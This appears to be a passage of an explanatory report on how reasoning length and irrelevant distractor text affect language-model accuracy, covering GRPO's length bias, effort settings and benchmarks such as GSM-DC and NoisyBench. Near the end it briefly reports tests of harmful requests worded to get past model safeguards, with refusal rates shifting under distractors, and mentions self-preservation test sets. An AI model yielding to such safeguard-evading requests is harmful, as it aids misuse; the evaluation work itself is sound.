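Shortening the traces this way lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points. In the 7B model, changing the opening to "First" removed about two thirds of the remaining tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, which fits the high redundancy that Zhai and colleagues found on the same kind of problem. Longer traces helped more on the competition problems of MATH-500. When the Llama-based model's opening changed from "To" or "First" to "Okay", the remaining length rose from 278 tokens to about 1,990 and accuracy rose from 53.4% to 66.8%. Changing the opening had less effect on programming problems, where switching to a short opening removed only 5% to 13% of the remaining tokens.

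The first token can still matter 200 tokens later because it remains in the prefix, where the attention mechanism can draw on it directly. Liu, Yan and colleagues compared the model's next-token probabilities under a short opening and a long one, with the rest of the text identical. At position *t* they calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$J_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t^{\text{short}} \,\|\, m_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t^{\text{long}} \,\|\, m_t), \qquad m_t = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_t^{\text{short}} + p_t^{\text{long}}),$$

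where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. *Jₜ* is zero when the opening makes no difference to the next token. The 10% of positions with the highest values accounted for between 69% and 82% of the total.

The experimenters then blocked attention from the high-scoring positions back to the first token. This reduced the difference in length between traces that began with "First" and those that began with "Okay" by 51% to 96%. Blocking it at every third position had less effect, even though this affected more positions (33%, compared with at most about 23%). In another test, they kept the original opening but drew the next token at the high-scoring positions from the probabilities that the other opening would have produced. Traces that began with "First" became 3.7 to 7.9 times as long, and traces that began with "Okay" became 53% to 90% shorter.

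All three models learned from R1's traces, so models with a different training history may have other openings, or none with such a strong effect. The experiment also measured each trace only up to 8,192 tokens, so it understates the length of the longest ones. Even so, when ranking several answers to a question by length, it would help to record how each trace begins, because part of the ranking may reflect a random choice of opening. Sheng and colleagues' probe uses activations from before the model chooses an opening, which may explain some of the variation the probe does not predict.

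### How training can favour long wrong answers

The advantage formula that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero belongs to a training algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). After calculating the advantages, GRPO averages over the tokens of each output. Leaving aside a rule that limits the size of each update, output *i*, with advantage *Aᵢ* and length |*yᵢ*|, contributes

$$\frac{A_i}{|y_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \log p(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,t-1})$$

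to the quantity that training increases. Each token therefore has a weight of *Aᵢ*/|*yᵢ*|.

Suppose two wrong answers, one 1,000 tokens long and the other 4,000, both have an advantage of −1. Dividing by length gives each token of the shorter answer a weight of −0.001 and each token of the longer one −0.00025, so training discourages the longer answer's tokens only a quarter as strongly. If both answers are right and have an advantage of +1, training encourages each token of the shorter one more strongly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that GRPO therefore favours short answers among the right ones and long answers among the wrong ones. They found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose published formula does not contain it.

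Their correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the length of each output. It also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with each version. Under both, responses became longer as the rewards rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the rewards had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO restrained this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems. So the bias can explain part of the lengthening in models such as R1-Zero, but not all of it, because responses still lengthened after the correction. The correction also makes the training updates noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

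Other experiments suggest the same. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong responses than when it used only right ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO and found that its wrong responses tended to be longer than its right ones. This result is weaker evidence of a bias, because question difficulty may explain the gap.

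The difficulty of the training questions also affects how long a model reasons. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that a hard training set produces more wrong attempts, and that GRPO's averaging then pushes length up until the model can solve most of the questions. The choice of questions can also change which lengths earn the reward. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), Liu, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text. Its responses shrank when they used only a broad set of science and diagram questions, and grew when they added mathematics problems that required more complex reasoning.

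Liu, Yin and colleagues consider GRPO's length bias fairly unimportant in practice, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance within each update. They see a larger problem in GSPO, a later method that also averages over the length of each response but limits updates for whole responses instead of single tokens. Under its usual settings, these limits discard more wrong responses than right ones, so the right responses dominate and the preference for short right answers prevails. With all other settings equal, the same image-and-text model's responses grew longer during training under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

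Later methods correct the averaging in different ways. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group of responses, so a token's weight no longer depends on the length of its response. Liu, Yin and colleagues' LUSPO multiplies each response's contribution in GSPO by its length, which cancels the division. Training with LUSPO raised scores on a mathematics competition by up to 6.9 percentage points over GSPO. Developers can also include length in the reward, for example by penalizing responses close to the maximum length.

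Training by imitation may weaken the link between trace length and difficulty. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* cites earlier work in which trace length had an average correlation with human response times of 0.64 for models trained with reinforcement learning, but 0.34 for smaller models trained on those models' traces. This matters for the probe and first-token experiments because most of their models learned by imitation.

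### Whether an effort level acts as a cap

A higher effort level could make a model spend extra tokens on the questions that need them, or just permit longer traces everywhere. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* compared low, medium and high effort for GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on six reasoning tasks. The correlation between trace length and human response times hardly changed with effort level. The between-task correlation was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high, and the tasks ranked in the same order by token count at every level.

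In the study's interpretation, effort caps the length of a trace, while training has already determined how the model divides tokens between questions. The arithmetic results fit this interpretation, since average trace lengths were almost equal at high and low effort, as they would be if the traces were too short to reach any cap.

However, the setting changed trace lengths only modestly on the other tasks as well, so the division of tokens had little opportunity to change. The study also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about 2.4 times as likely if effort had no influence on the correlation as if it had one, which is below the usual threshold of 3 for even moderate evidence.

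The results in *BiasTrace* fit a cap less well. A cap would shorten only long traces, but low effort removed many of GPT-OSS-120B's traces, although they were already short at medium effort. An experimenter can check for a cap by plotting trace lengths at each effort level. A cap would make the lengths bunch together at a maximum, whereas a general reduction would also shorten traces far below it.

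### Effort settings in current products

Anthropic calls its current system adaptive thinking because the model determines for each request whether to write a trace and how long to make it. At the default effort level, which is high, Claude almost always writes one. The software inserts the effort value into the prompt, so the setting works at least partly as text that the model processes. Ordinary wording can have a similar effect. Anthropic suggests "Please think hard before responding" to encourage reasoning on a single message and "Answer directly without deliberating" to suppress it, but warns that results can depend on the exact phrase.

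Developers cannot turn off thinking at any effort level on Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's support pages. They can turn it off on Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5, but only at high effort or below. A test that needs a condition without a reasoning trace has to use a model that lets developers turn thinking off.

Effort level affects not only tool use but also how many files Claude reads and how many steps it takes before checking with the user, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. Comparing effort levels on a task with files and tools therefore does not isolate the effect of longer reasoning. At a higher effort level, the model may also read more irrelevant material.

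OpenAI's models also take named effort levels, which vary by model. According to Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning*, a guide for developers who use Docker's software to run AI agents, o1 and o3-mini accept only low, medium and high. The "xhigh" level requires GPT-5.2 or later, and "none" and "max" require GPT-5.6 or later. Docker's "none" setting switches reasoning off on GPT-5.6 and later, but older OpenAI reasoning models still produce hidden reasoning tokens that count towards the output limit. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the models in *Argo-Bench*, also has effort levels.

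Anthropic describes its levels in words, such as "moderate thinking" for medium, and gives no token counts. Users can measure the effect of each level on their own questions, but they cannot examine what causes it as they could with an open model. The probe requires access to a model's activations, and the first-token experiment requires control over the text of the trace. OpenAI's interface provides neither for its hidden reasoning.

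## Building a test with irrelevant information

To test whether irrelevant text misleads a model, an experimenter asks it the same questions with and without a distractor and compares its accuracy. The effort level and output limit stay the same in both versions, so the model can reason for as long as it ordinarily would. The result depends heavily on the kind of text the experimenter adds and on whether it leaves the right answer unchanged.

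### Kinds of distractor

Most of the distractors below could go with the question about the apple and the orange, but the logical rule belongs with a question about a chain of rules.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Extra sentence with numbers | "A friend picked 12 pears on Tuesday." |
| Code | A line of Python, `price = 3 * 14`, that the question never uses |
| Random document | An encyclopedia article about religion in Thailand |
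| Old conversation | An earlier request to translate a recipe into Portuguese |
| Extra logical rule | "If Y₀ then Y₁", when the question is whether X₄ follows from X₀ |
| Hard negative | A page on how greengrocers count apples and oranges |

These kinds overlap. The sentence about the pears, for example, is both an extra sentence with numbers and a hard negative. It helps to record both a distractor's form and how closely it resembles the question. *Lost in the Noise* sorted pairs of questions and distractors into five groups by how similar the two texts were, and found that accuracy fell as similarity rose.

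### Irrelevant text and misleading text

An irrelevant sentence can be true but has no bearing on the answer, whereas a false or misleading sentence does. For example, "Your friend counted three fruits" is misleading because it offers a wrong answer to the question. If a model answers incorrectly after irrelevant text, it has failed to pick out the information the question needs. With false text, it may instead have found the right passage and accepted it, perhaps because the prompt told it to rely on the text provided.

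In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) measured the two effects one after the other. They took questions that require several facts from different documents, such as who founded the company that distributed a certain film. They rewrote the documents so that the intermediate facts and the final answer became fictional, and told the models to answer from the text alone. Then they added paragraphs that led from the same question to wrong answers.

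Gemini 2.5 Pro gave exactly the right answer to 59.1% of the questions with the original documents, 50.9% with the fictional ones and 47.7% after extra paragraphs were added. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model without a reasoning trace, scored 35.0%, 24.8% and 19.3%. So most of the loss came from the fictional documents, which contradicted what the models had learned in training. This is less certain for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because another comparison in the same paper puts its final score at 44.3%. Neither model got any answer right without the documents, so they could not have answered from memory.

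A good score with irrelevant text does not guarantee a good score with contradictory text. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b made no mistakes when given 128 irrelevant rules. When they gave it one irrelevant rule and a statement that contradicted a step in the logic chain, it gave the expected answer, "Indeterminate", only 72.5% of the time. Their prompt did not tell models to use that word for contradictions, so some of the errors may be misunderstandings.

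Some benchmarks combine several such failures in one score. *DNR Bench* (Hashemi, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can avoid unnecessary reasoning. According to ServiceNow's *DNR-Bench Leaderboard*, its prompts are easy for people and for models without an extended chain of thought, but unexpectedly difficult for reasoning models. The prompts fall into five categories: references to things that don't exist, ambiguous situations that call for neutrality, flawed mathematics problems, redundant information, and questions with too little information to answer. Only the redundant-information category tests distraction, so a low overall score does not show that irrelevant text misled the model.

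### Controls

The clean prompt should match the distractor prompt word for word apart from the added text. Some tests use only questions that the model has already answered correctly in their clean form. This can exaggerate the distractor's effect, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If a model has a 0.8 probability of getting each question right, it will miss about 20% of the questions it answered correctly the first time when they are asked again without a distractor. Asking the clean version twice shows how many errors to expect from this variation alone.

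A second control is neutral filler, meaning text of the same length as the distractor that contains no numbers, names or instructions the model might try to use. Without it, the test cannot separate the content of the distractor from the length of the prompt, since long prompts can lower accuracy by themselves. If *A* stands for accuracy, the total loss splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{distractor}} = (A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{filler}}) + (A_{\text{filler}} - A_{\text{distractor}}).$$

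If a model scores 90% on clean prompts, 84% with 12,000 tokens of filler and 70% with 12,000 tokens of distractor, then 6 of the 20 points lost come from length and 14 from content.

The experimenter also has to check that the distractor doesn't change the right answer. This is easiest when software generates the question, because the software can keep the distractor out of the calculation. Documents written by a language model need closer checking. For *Lost in the Noise*, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote hard negatives, then checked whether each one left the question intact and whether it gave away the answer. These checks removed 2.7% of the samples.

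Those checks were not well suited to the task. The instructions for both describe a distractor as an incorrect answer option, and one tests whether the distractor belongs to the same category as the right answer, such as a wrong date when the answer is a date. That makes sense for a multiple-choice option but not for a long document.

One of the published failures suggests that the test included a faulty distractor. In the question, Noor Al-Mutairi and Miguel Aguilar refused to sign a permission slip, and the model must decide which of them strictly obeys their husband. The expected answer is that there is not enough information. In its trace, however, the model cites a story from the added document in which Noor listened to her husband and accepted his view. If the document does contain that story, it is relevant to the question. A person can catch such cases by reading a sample of the distractors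 together with their questions.

Testing several numbers of distractors is also useful, since a steady decline in performance is stronger evidence than a single drop. To keep prompt length nearly constant, an experimenter can add 16 sentences to each prompt, making 0, 1, 4 or 16 of them distractors and the rest filler.

The distractor's position should stay fixed unless the test is about position. In *Lost in the Noise*, old conversations did the most damage when they came after the question, because the models tended to answer the last message they received. This is an error about which question to answer, so the paper's main test puts the distractors before the question.

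### From one added sentence to fifteen

GSM-IC, an early test of this kind that Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. According to *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025), a single irrelevant sentence could lower accuracy substantially, even on problems the models had solved without it. Examples that contained irrelevant text made the models more robust, as did a majority vote over several answers. Larger and more advanced models also lost accuracy on GSM-Plus, a later benchmark that added sentences on the same topic as the problem.

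In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added "No-Op" clauses to math problems, which seem relevant but do not affect the calculation. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, yet some models subtracted the five small ones. Adding such clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65%. The researchers took this as a sign that models imitate patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. Models could also subtract the five because they guess that the question's author intended it, since schoolbook problems rarely mention a number for no reason.

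Adding a single irrelevant sentence to a problem cannot show how the effect grows with more distractors. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a test in which software controls both the number of distractors and the number of steps in the solution. The software first draws a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow means that one quantity depends on another. It picks a path through the graph as the solution and turns unused nodes into distractors, which can depend on quantities in the solution but never affect them. It then turns each relation into a sentence and shuffles the sentences.

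One of their problems contains these three relevant statements:

- The Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets.
- The Science Park has 1 more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets.
- The Arts Campus has 4 times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets.

The question is how many Meat Markets the Arts Campus has. There are 3 + 1 = 4 Zion Markets and 4 × 4 = 16 Meat Markets. The benchmark keeps numbers small by using arithmetic modulo 5, which takes only the remainder after division by 5, so the answer is 1.

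The problem also has two distractors. One is that the Engineering Campus has 4 T&T Supermarkets, which is unrelated to the other quantities. The other defines the number of Seafood Supermarkets as the sum of the three relevant quantities. A model that computes this sum does unnecessary work, even if all its calculations are correct.

Yang and colleagues graded the steps as well as the answer. Step accuracy is the share of solutions in which every equation is right and uses quantities the model has already defined. Path accuracy is the share that use all the necessary quantities and no others, regardless of arithmetic. They tested six models on problems with two to five solution steps and 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. The prompts included five worked examples and a section that set out the relevant relations.

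On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Final-answer accuracy fell less. One reason may be that an error in an unnecessary calculation doesn't necessarily affect the answer. Another is that the answer has only five possible values, so a guess is right about one time in five. None of the six models tested was a dedicated reasoning model, so these figures do not show how a model with a long reasoning trace would do.

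The decline was steeper for problems with more steps. Yang and colleagues describe it with a power law,

$$E \propto m^{\delta},$$

where *E* is the error rate and *m* the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta they give *δ* as about 0.11 at two steps and 0.49 at five. The second value does not fit the step accuracies above. Grok-3-Beta's error rate rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4, whereas 15^0.49 is about 3.8, which would put the final error rate above 100%. An exponent of about 0.13 would match those two points. The falling accuracies are therefore better evidence than the fitted curve.

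GSM-DC has no neutral filler, but fifteen short sentences add only a few hundred tokens, so length alone is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

### Extra logical rules

Islam and colleagues used irrelevant rules that have no connection to the solution. Each prompt contains a four-step chain of rules, from "If X₀ then X₁" to "If X₃ then X₄", mixed with up to 128 other rules. Given that X₀ is true, the model must decide whether X₄ is true. The actual prompts use random strings instead of names such as X₀, so a model cannot find the chain by following alphabetical or numerical order.

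They tested sixteen open-weight models on 20 prompts for each number of irrelevant rules. They doubled the number from 1 up to 128, but for most models they stopped once accuracy fell below 95%. The table gives some results at the largest number of rules each model reached.

| Model | Reasoning trace | Irrelevant rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss:20b | Yes | 128 | 100% |
| qwen3.5-9b | Yes | 128 | 100% |
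| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 128 | 80% |
| deepseek-r1:14b | Yes | 64 | 65% |
| mistral-small3.2:24b | No | 128 | 100% |
| llama-3.1-8b-instruct | No | 32 | 90% |

Most models stayed accurate with up to 32 irrelevant rules, and reasoning traces did not reliably help. Deepseek-r1:14b scored 65%, but it is a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, so its score is weak evidence of how R1 itself would perform.

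With only 20 prompts per condition, the percentages are imprecise. A score of 13 out of 20 has a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 82%, and 20 out of 20 has one of about 84% to 100%. The gap between deepseek-r1:14b and the best models is therefore probably real, but a perfect score does not show that a model is never distracted. One of deepseek-r1:14b's seven errors was a response with no readable answer.

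Another part of the benchmark, where all the rules belong to a single chain, provides a rough check on the effect of prompt length. With 64 rules in the chain, deepseek-r1:14b still scored at least 95%, but its score fell to 65% when only 4 of 68 rules mattered. The two prompts are about equally long, and the first requires many more steps, so the model seems to have trouble finding the relevant rules among the others.

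These distractors may be easier to ignore than those in GSM-DC. A model that starts at X₀ and looks for the next rule never reaches an irrelevant one, whereas GSM-DC's distractors can use quantities the model has just calculated. The comparison is loose because the two benchmarks also use different models and scoring rules.

The right answer in this part of the benchmark is always "True", so a model that tends to answer "True" would score well without following the rules. This could be happening, because when the rules contradicted each other, all seven models without a reasoning trace usually answered "True" and almost never gave the expected "Indeterminate". A better test would sometimes ask about a conclusion that does not follow. For example, if the prompt contains "If Y₀ then Y₁" but never states Y₀, the answer to whether Y₁ is true should be "Indeterminate".

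Islam and colleagues exclude responses that run out of tokens and report them separately. This prevents a small output limit from looking like poor reasoning. But distractors can lengthen traces, so the excluded responses may include those most affected by distraction. Reporting accuracy both with and without them would show how much the exclusion changes the results.

### Documents, conversations and hard negatives

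NoisyBench, the benchmark in *Lost in the Noise*, covers a wider range of tasks than GSM-DC or the logic benchmark. It takes 2,766 questions from eleven existing datasets in four areas:

- Answering questions from documents: SealQA, MultihopRAG and Musique.
- Reasoning: BBEH-Mini (logic), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond.
- Alignment: two sets of questions about self-awareness and self-preservation, and BBQ, which tests for social bias.
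- Tool use: the retail and airline parts of TauBench, where a model has to act as a customer service agent.

Each question appears in four conditions: alone, with a random document, with an old conversation between a user and a chatbot, and with a hard negative. The hard negatives for the document questions came from the original datasets, and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the seven tested models, and it rechecked answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong, so its own results deserve some caution.

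The first three columns of figures below give the reported drop in each model's average score from the clean condition. The last column gives the drop for hard negatives, recalculated using an ordinary average of the same eleven scores.

| Model | Random document | Old conversation | Hard negative | Hard negative, ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.0% | 19.6% | 38.3% | 29% |
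| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 19.3% | 35.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 25.3% | 17.9% | 34.2% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.1% | 23.8% | 30.3% | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 15.2% | 16.1% | 40.5% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 22.6% | 20.4% | 43.9% | 36% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2% | 29.2% | 80.6% | 45% |

Hard negatives lowered every model's scores the most. Most distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens, and NoisyBench has no neutral filler, so length may explain part of each drop. But length cannot easily explain the differences between conditions, because the old conversations were the longest on average and lowered scores less than the hard negatives did. In another test, which kept the total length constant, mixing several kinds of distractor lowered scores more than any single kind did.

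The summary of *Lost in the Noise* gives a fall of "up to 80%" in state-of-the-art models. That figure belongs to R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that had the lowest average of the seven even without distractors. It also depends on the use of a harmonic mean, which for eleven scores *s₁* to *s₁₁* is

$$H = \frac{11}{\frac{1}{s_1} + \frac{1}{s_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{s_{11}}}.$$

A very low score can dominate a harmonic mean because its reciprocal is very large. With hard negatives, R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 0.8 on the retail part of TauBench, down from 10.2. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, while the reciprocals of the other ten scores add up to 0.49. The harmonic mean is therefore 11/1.74, or about 6.3, which is about 80% lower than the 32.4 in the clean condition.

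The ordinary average falls from 48.5 to 26.8, or about 45%. Without the retail score, the harmonic mean falls by about 51%. If the retail score had been 0.4 instead of 0.8, the harmonic mean would have been 3.7 instead of 6.3, while the ordinary average would have changed by less than 0.04. A fall of 45% is still large, but the headline figure mostly reflects one task that the model could barely do in the first place.

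Scoring by pass@*k* can also hide distraction, because it counts a question as correct if at least one of *k* attempts is right. NoisyBench uses pass@*k* for most datasets and sets *k* to 8 where the original dataset did not specify it. If a distractor cut the chance of a right answer from 90% to 50% per attempt, the chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts would still be over 99%. For a model that will normally answer once, single-attempt accuracy is a better measure.

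An average over such different datasets also hides how much the results vary. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on AIME 2025. Models also differed on the same dataset, with GPT-OSS-120B losing 3 points on AIME and DeepSeek-R1 losing nearly 35. Someone choosing a model for a job should therefore look at the datasets closest to it, or build a test from their own questions and the irrelevant material that usually accompanies them.

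In the main results of *Lost in the Noise*, the hard-negative condition lowered scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1. The paper wrongly cites these falls as evidence that even random text can make a model misbehave. Gemini scored 90.0 with random documents and 84.0 with old conversations, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.0 and 85.0. The question about Noor and Miguel is of the same type, so some of the large falls may come from documents that offered evidence for an answer.

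Larger models were generally more robust. Among six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the clearest improvement came between 4 and 8 billion, but the two largest did about equally well. Giving models tools such as document search and a calculator raised their scores on clean questions but lowered them in all three distractor conditions. The researchers suggest that such systems rely on irrelevant text too readily and then carry early mistakes into later steps.

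Irrelevant text did not always make models behave worse. The researchers also tested harmful requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. On one set, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 36% of requests without a distractor and 50% with a random document, while GPT-OSS-120B's refusals fell from 79% to 74%. Refusals of harmless questions fell or hardly changed, so Gemini 2.5 Pro was not just refusing more of everything.

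## Running the test at several reasoning lengths

Repeating a distractor test at several reasoning lengths shows whether longer reasoning reduces the accuracy a model loses to distractors or adds to the loss. A test at a single effort level measures only the size of the loss. The results so far depend on the model and the task. With longer reasoning, Claude models became less accurate on simple counting questions that included irrelevant text, while OpenAI's o1 models and several open-weight models became better at resisting hostile text.

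### Three setups

Gema and colleagues tested nine reasoning models: three from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4), three from OpenAI (o3-mini, o4-mini and o3) and three with public weights (Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1). Besides the controlled and natural setups, they used a "cautioned" one, in which they gave the model a budget but told it that it didn't have to use all of it.

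| Setup | Instruction about length | Answers per question | One point on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Use all of a stated budget | 3 at each budget | All answers at one budget |
| Natural | None | 5 | All answers of one rank, from shortest to longest |
| Cautioned | A stated budget, which the model need not use up | 3 at each budget | All answers at one budget |

In the controlled setup, the prompt for the Claude and open-weight models specified a number of tokens and included a keyword such as "think harder" or "ultrathink". To test these models without reasoning, the experimenters switched off Claude's thinking and gave the open-weight models an empty reasoning trace. OpenAI's models had only low, medium and high effort settings, so their curves begin with some reasoning, which makes comparisons between companies uneven.

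Larger requests lengthened the traces, but not in proportion. Gema and colleagues called the correlation modest in their July 2025 preprint, but in the journal version that December they wrote only that every model produced more tokens when they requested more. Anyone repeating the test should check how far apart the actual lengths are. If requests for 1,024 and 16,384 tokens produce traces of 700 and 900 tokens, a flat accuracy curve is no evidence that long reasoning is harmless.

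The natural setup makes no such request and instead ranks each question's answers by length. Suppose a model's five answers run from 200 to 700 tokens on an easy question and from 900 to 2,000 on a harder one. The first point on the curve combines the two shortest answers, averaging 550 tokens, and the last combines the two longest, averaging 1,350. Every point includes one answer to each question, so the long end has no more hard questions than the short end. The ranking still does not prove that length causes errors, as a reader of Gema and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong pointed out.

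The cautioned setup tests whether the instruction to use every token causes a decline in accuracy. If accuracy falls even when the model may stop early, that instruction cannot fully explain the decline.

Gema and colleagues counted a change in accuracy as a rise or fall only if it exceeded 2 percentage points and the confidence intervals did not overlap. They called a change of more than 2 points with overlapping intervals "noisy", and a smaller change "flat". The number of questions determines how small a change this test can detect. With 500 questions and an accuracy of 90%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±2.6 points, so a fall of 10 points is easy to detect. With 200 questions and an accuracy of 50%, the interval is about ±7 points.

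### Counting questions

The counting test has two sets of 2,500 questions, and the right answer is always 2. One set adds misleading mathematics, such as the riddle about the 61%, and the other adds Python snippets. Each set has 500 questions with one distractor, 500 with two, and so on up to five.

The table shows how accuracy changed from shorter to longer reasoning for three of the models.

| Model | Mathematics, controlled | Mathematics, natural | Code, controlled | Code, natural |
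|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Near 100% to 85–90% | Similar fall | Near 100% to about 80% | Smaller fall |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No clear trend | 70% to 30% with five distractors | Flat | Little change |
| o3 | Stable near 100% | Slight fall, still above 92% | Rise, from a lower level | Rise with one distractor, no steady trend with more |

Claude Opus 4 lost accuracy in both setups and with both kinds of distractor. Since the cautioned setup left it free to stop early, the instruction to use every token did not create the problem. That instruction may have made the problem worse, because accuracy on the code questions fell less in the cautioned setup. Claude Sonnet 4 followed a similar pattern. On the mathematics questions, these two models lost accuracy only when there were several distractors, whereas Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost accuracy with just one.

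DeepSeek-R1 has the steepest fall in accuracy, from 70% to 30%, but it appears only in the natural setup. In a summary for Anthropic's blog, Gema and colleagues write that both Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 become less accurate when they reason for longer about the fruit question. For R1, this describes the traces that happened to be long. Its accuracy showed no comparable fall when the experimenters asked for more tokens. They also ran a compressed version of R1 that stores each weight in 4 bits, so the original model might give somewhat different results.

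On the mathematics questions, o3 wrote shorter traces than Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1, and Gema and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why it was more stable. A fairer comparison would include only the range of lengths that all three models reached.

All three OpenAI models improved on the code questions with more effort, but Claude Opus 4 was still more accurate than any of them after its own accuracy declined. Choosing a model for this task therefore requires comparing accuracy levels as well as trends.

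On the mathematics questions in the controlled setup, only the three Claude models lost accuracy. Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B gained some accuracy between no reasoning and short reasoning, then levelled off, and o4-mini improved when there were several distractors. In the natural setup, seven of the nine models lost accuracy, and the exceptions were o3-mini and o3. Gema and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes most models less accurate on counting questions with distractors, particularly in the natural setup. On the mathematics questions, this conclusion holds only in the natural setup.

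On the code questions, the results in the natural setup were weaker. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 declined, Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed a noisy trend, and the others changed little overall, although o4-mini lost accuracy with three or more distractors. Under controlled budgets, the Claude models declined, and Qwen3-32B may have too. Gema and colleagues describe Qwen3-32B's trend as a fall in one part of the paper and as noisy in another.

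### A clean curve for comparison

Every question in the two main counting sets contains at least one distractor. Gema and colleagues can compare one distractor with five, but they cannot directly separate distraction from a general tendency to go wrong in long traces. A set of the same questions without distractors would show how longer reasoning affects the answers when there is nothing to ignore.

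In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, accuracy on mathematics problems first rose and then fell as the experimenters kept extending the reasoning trace. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues found that additional tokens bring much smaller gains at high budgets, and that extended reasoning is associated with abandoning correct answers.

The cleanest measure of distraction at a given length *L* is therefore the gap between two curves,

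$$D(L) = A_{\text{clean}}(L) - A_{\text{distractor}}(L),$$

where *A* is accuracy. Suppose accuracy with distractors falls from 85% at 1,000 tokens to 80% at 8,000. If clean accuracy stays at 95%, *D* grows from 10 to 15 points, and longer reasoning has made distraction worse. If clean accuracy falls from 95% to 90% over the same range, *D* stays at 10 points. The model then has a problem with long reasoning, but the distractor does no more harm at 8,000 tokens than at 1,000.

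For the fruit question, the clean curve would probably be close to 100% at every length, since the sum is 1 + 1. Claude Opus 4's decline is therefore probably due to the distractors. On harder questions, an experimenter cannot assume that the clean curve stays near 100% and has to measure both curves.

### Predicting grades and solving logic puzzles

Gema and colleagues also asked the models to predict students' grades, on a scale from 0 to 10, from facts about their lives such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Some of these facts had little or no connection with the grades. They measured the typical size of the error across 500 students. Without examples to learn from, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 made larger errors at higher requested budgets, while Qwen3-32B made smaller ones. In the natural setup, only Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse.

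Adding 8 or 16 example students with their actual grades to the prompt lowered every model's errors and removed the effect of reasoning length for all models except o3-mini. Longer reasoning may therefore do less harm when a prompt includes solved examples than a test without them would suggest.

A few extreme answers can shift the score on this task. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes gave a student's ID number as the grade, and the experimenters capped such errors at 1,000. Averaged over 1,500 predictions (500 students in three runs), one capped error adds about 0.7 to the score, far more than the 0.05 they required for a trend. It also widens the confidence interval, which makes a false trend somewhat less likely, but counting such answers separately would be safer.

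The logic puzzles, known as zebra puzzles, describe a row of people with different names, foods and hobbies, and ask for one fact that follows from the clues. They come in grids from 5×5 to 8×8, and all but the largest include distracting clues. All nine models were less accurate in their longer traces in the natural setup, but in the controlled setup, the three Claude models and o3-mini became more accurate with larger budgets, and the other five showed no clear trend.

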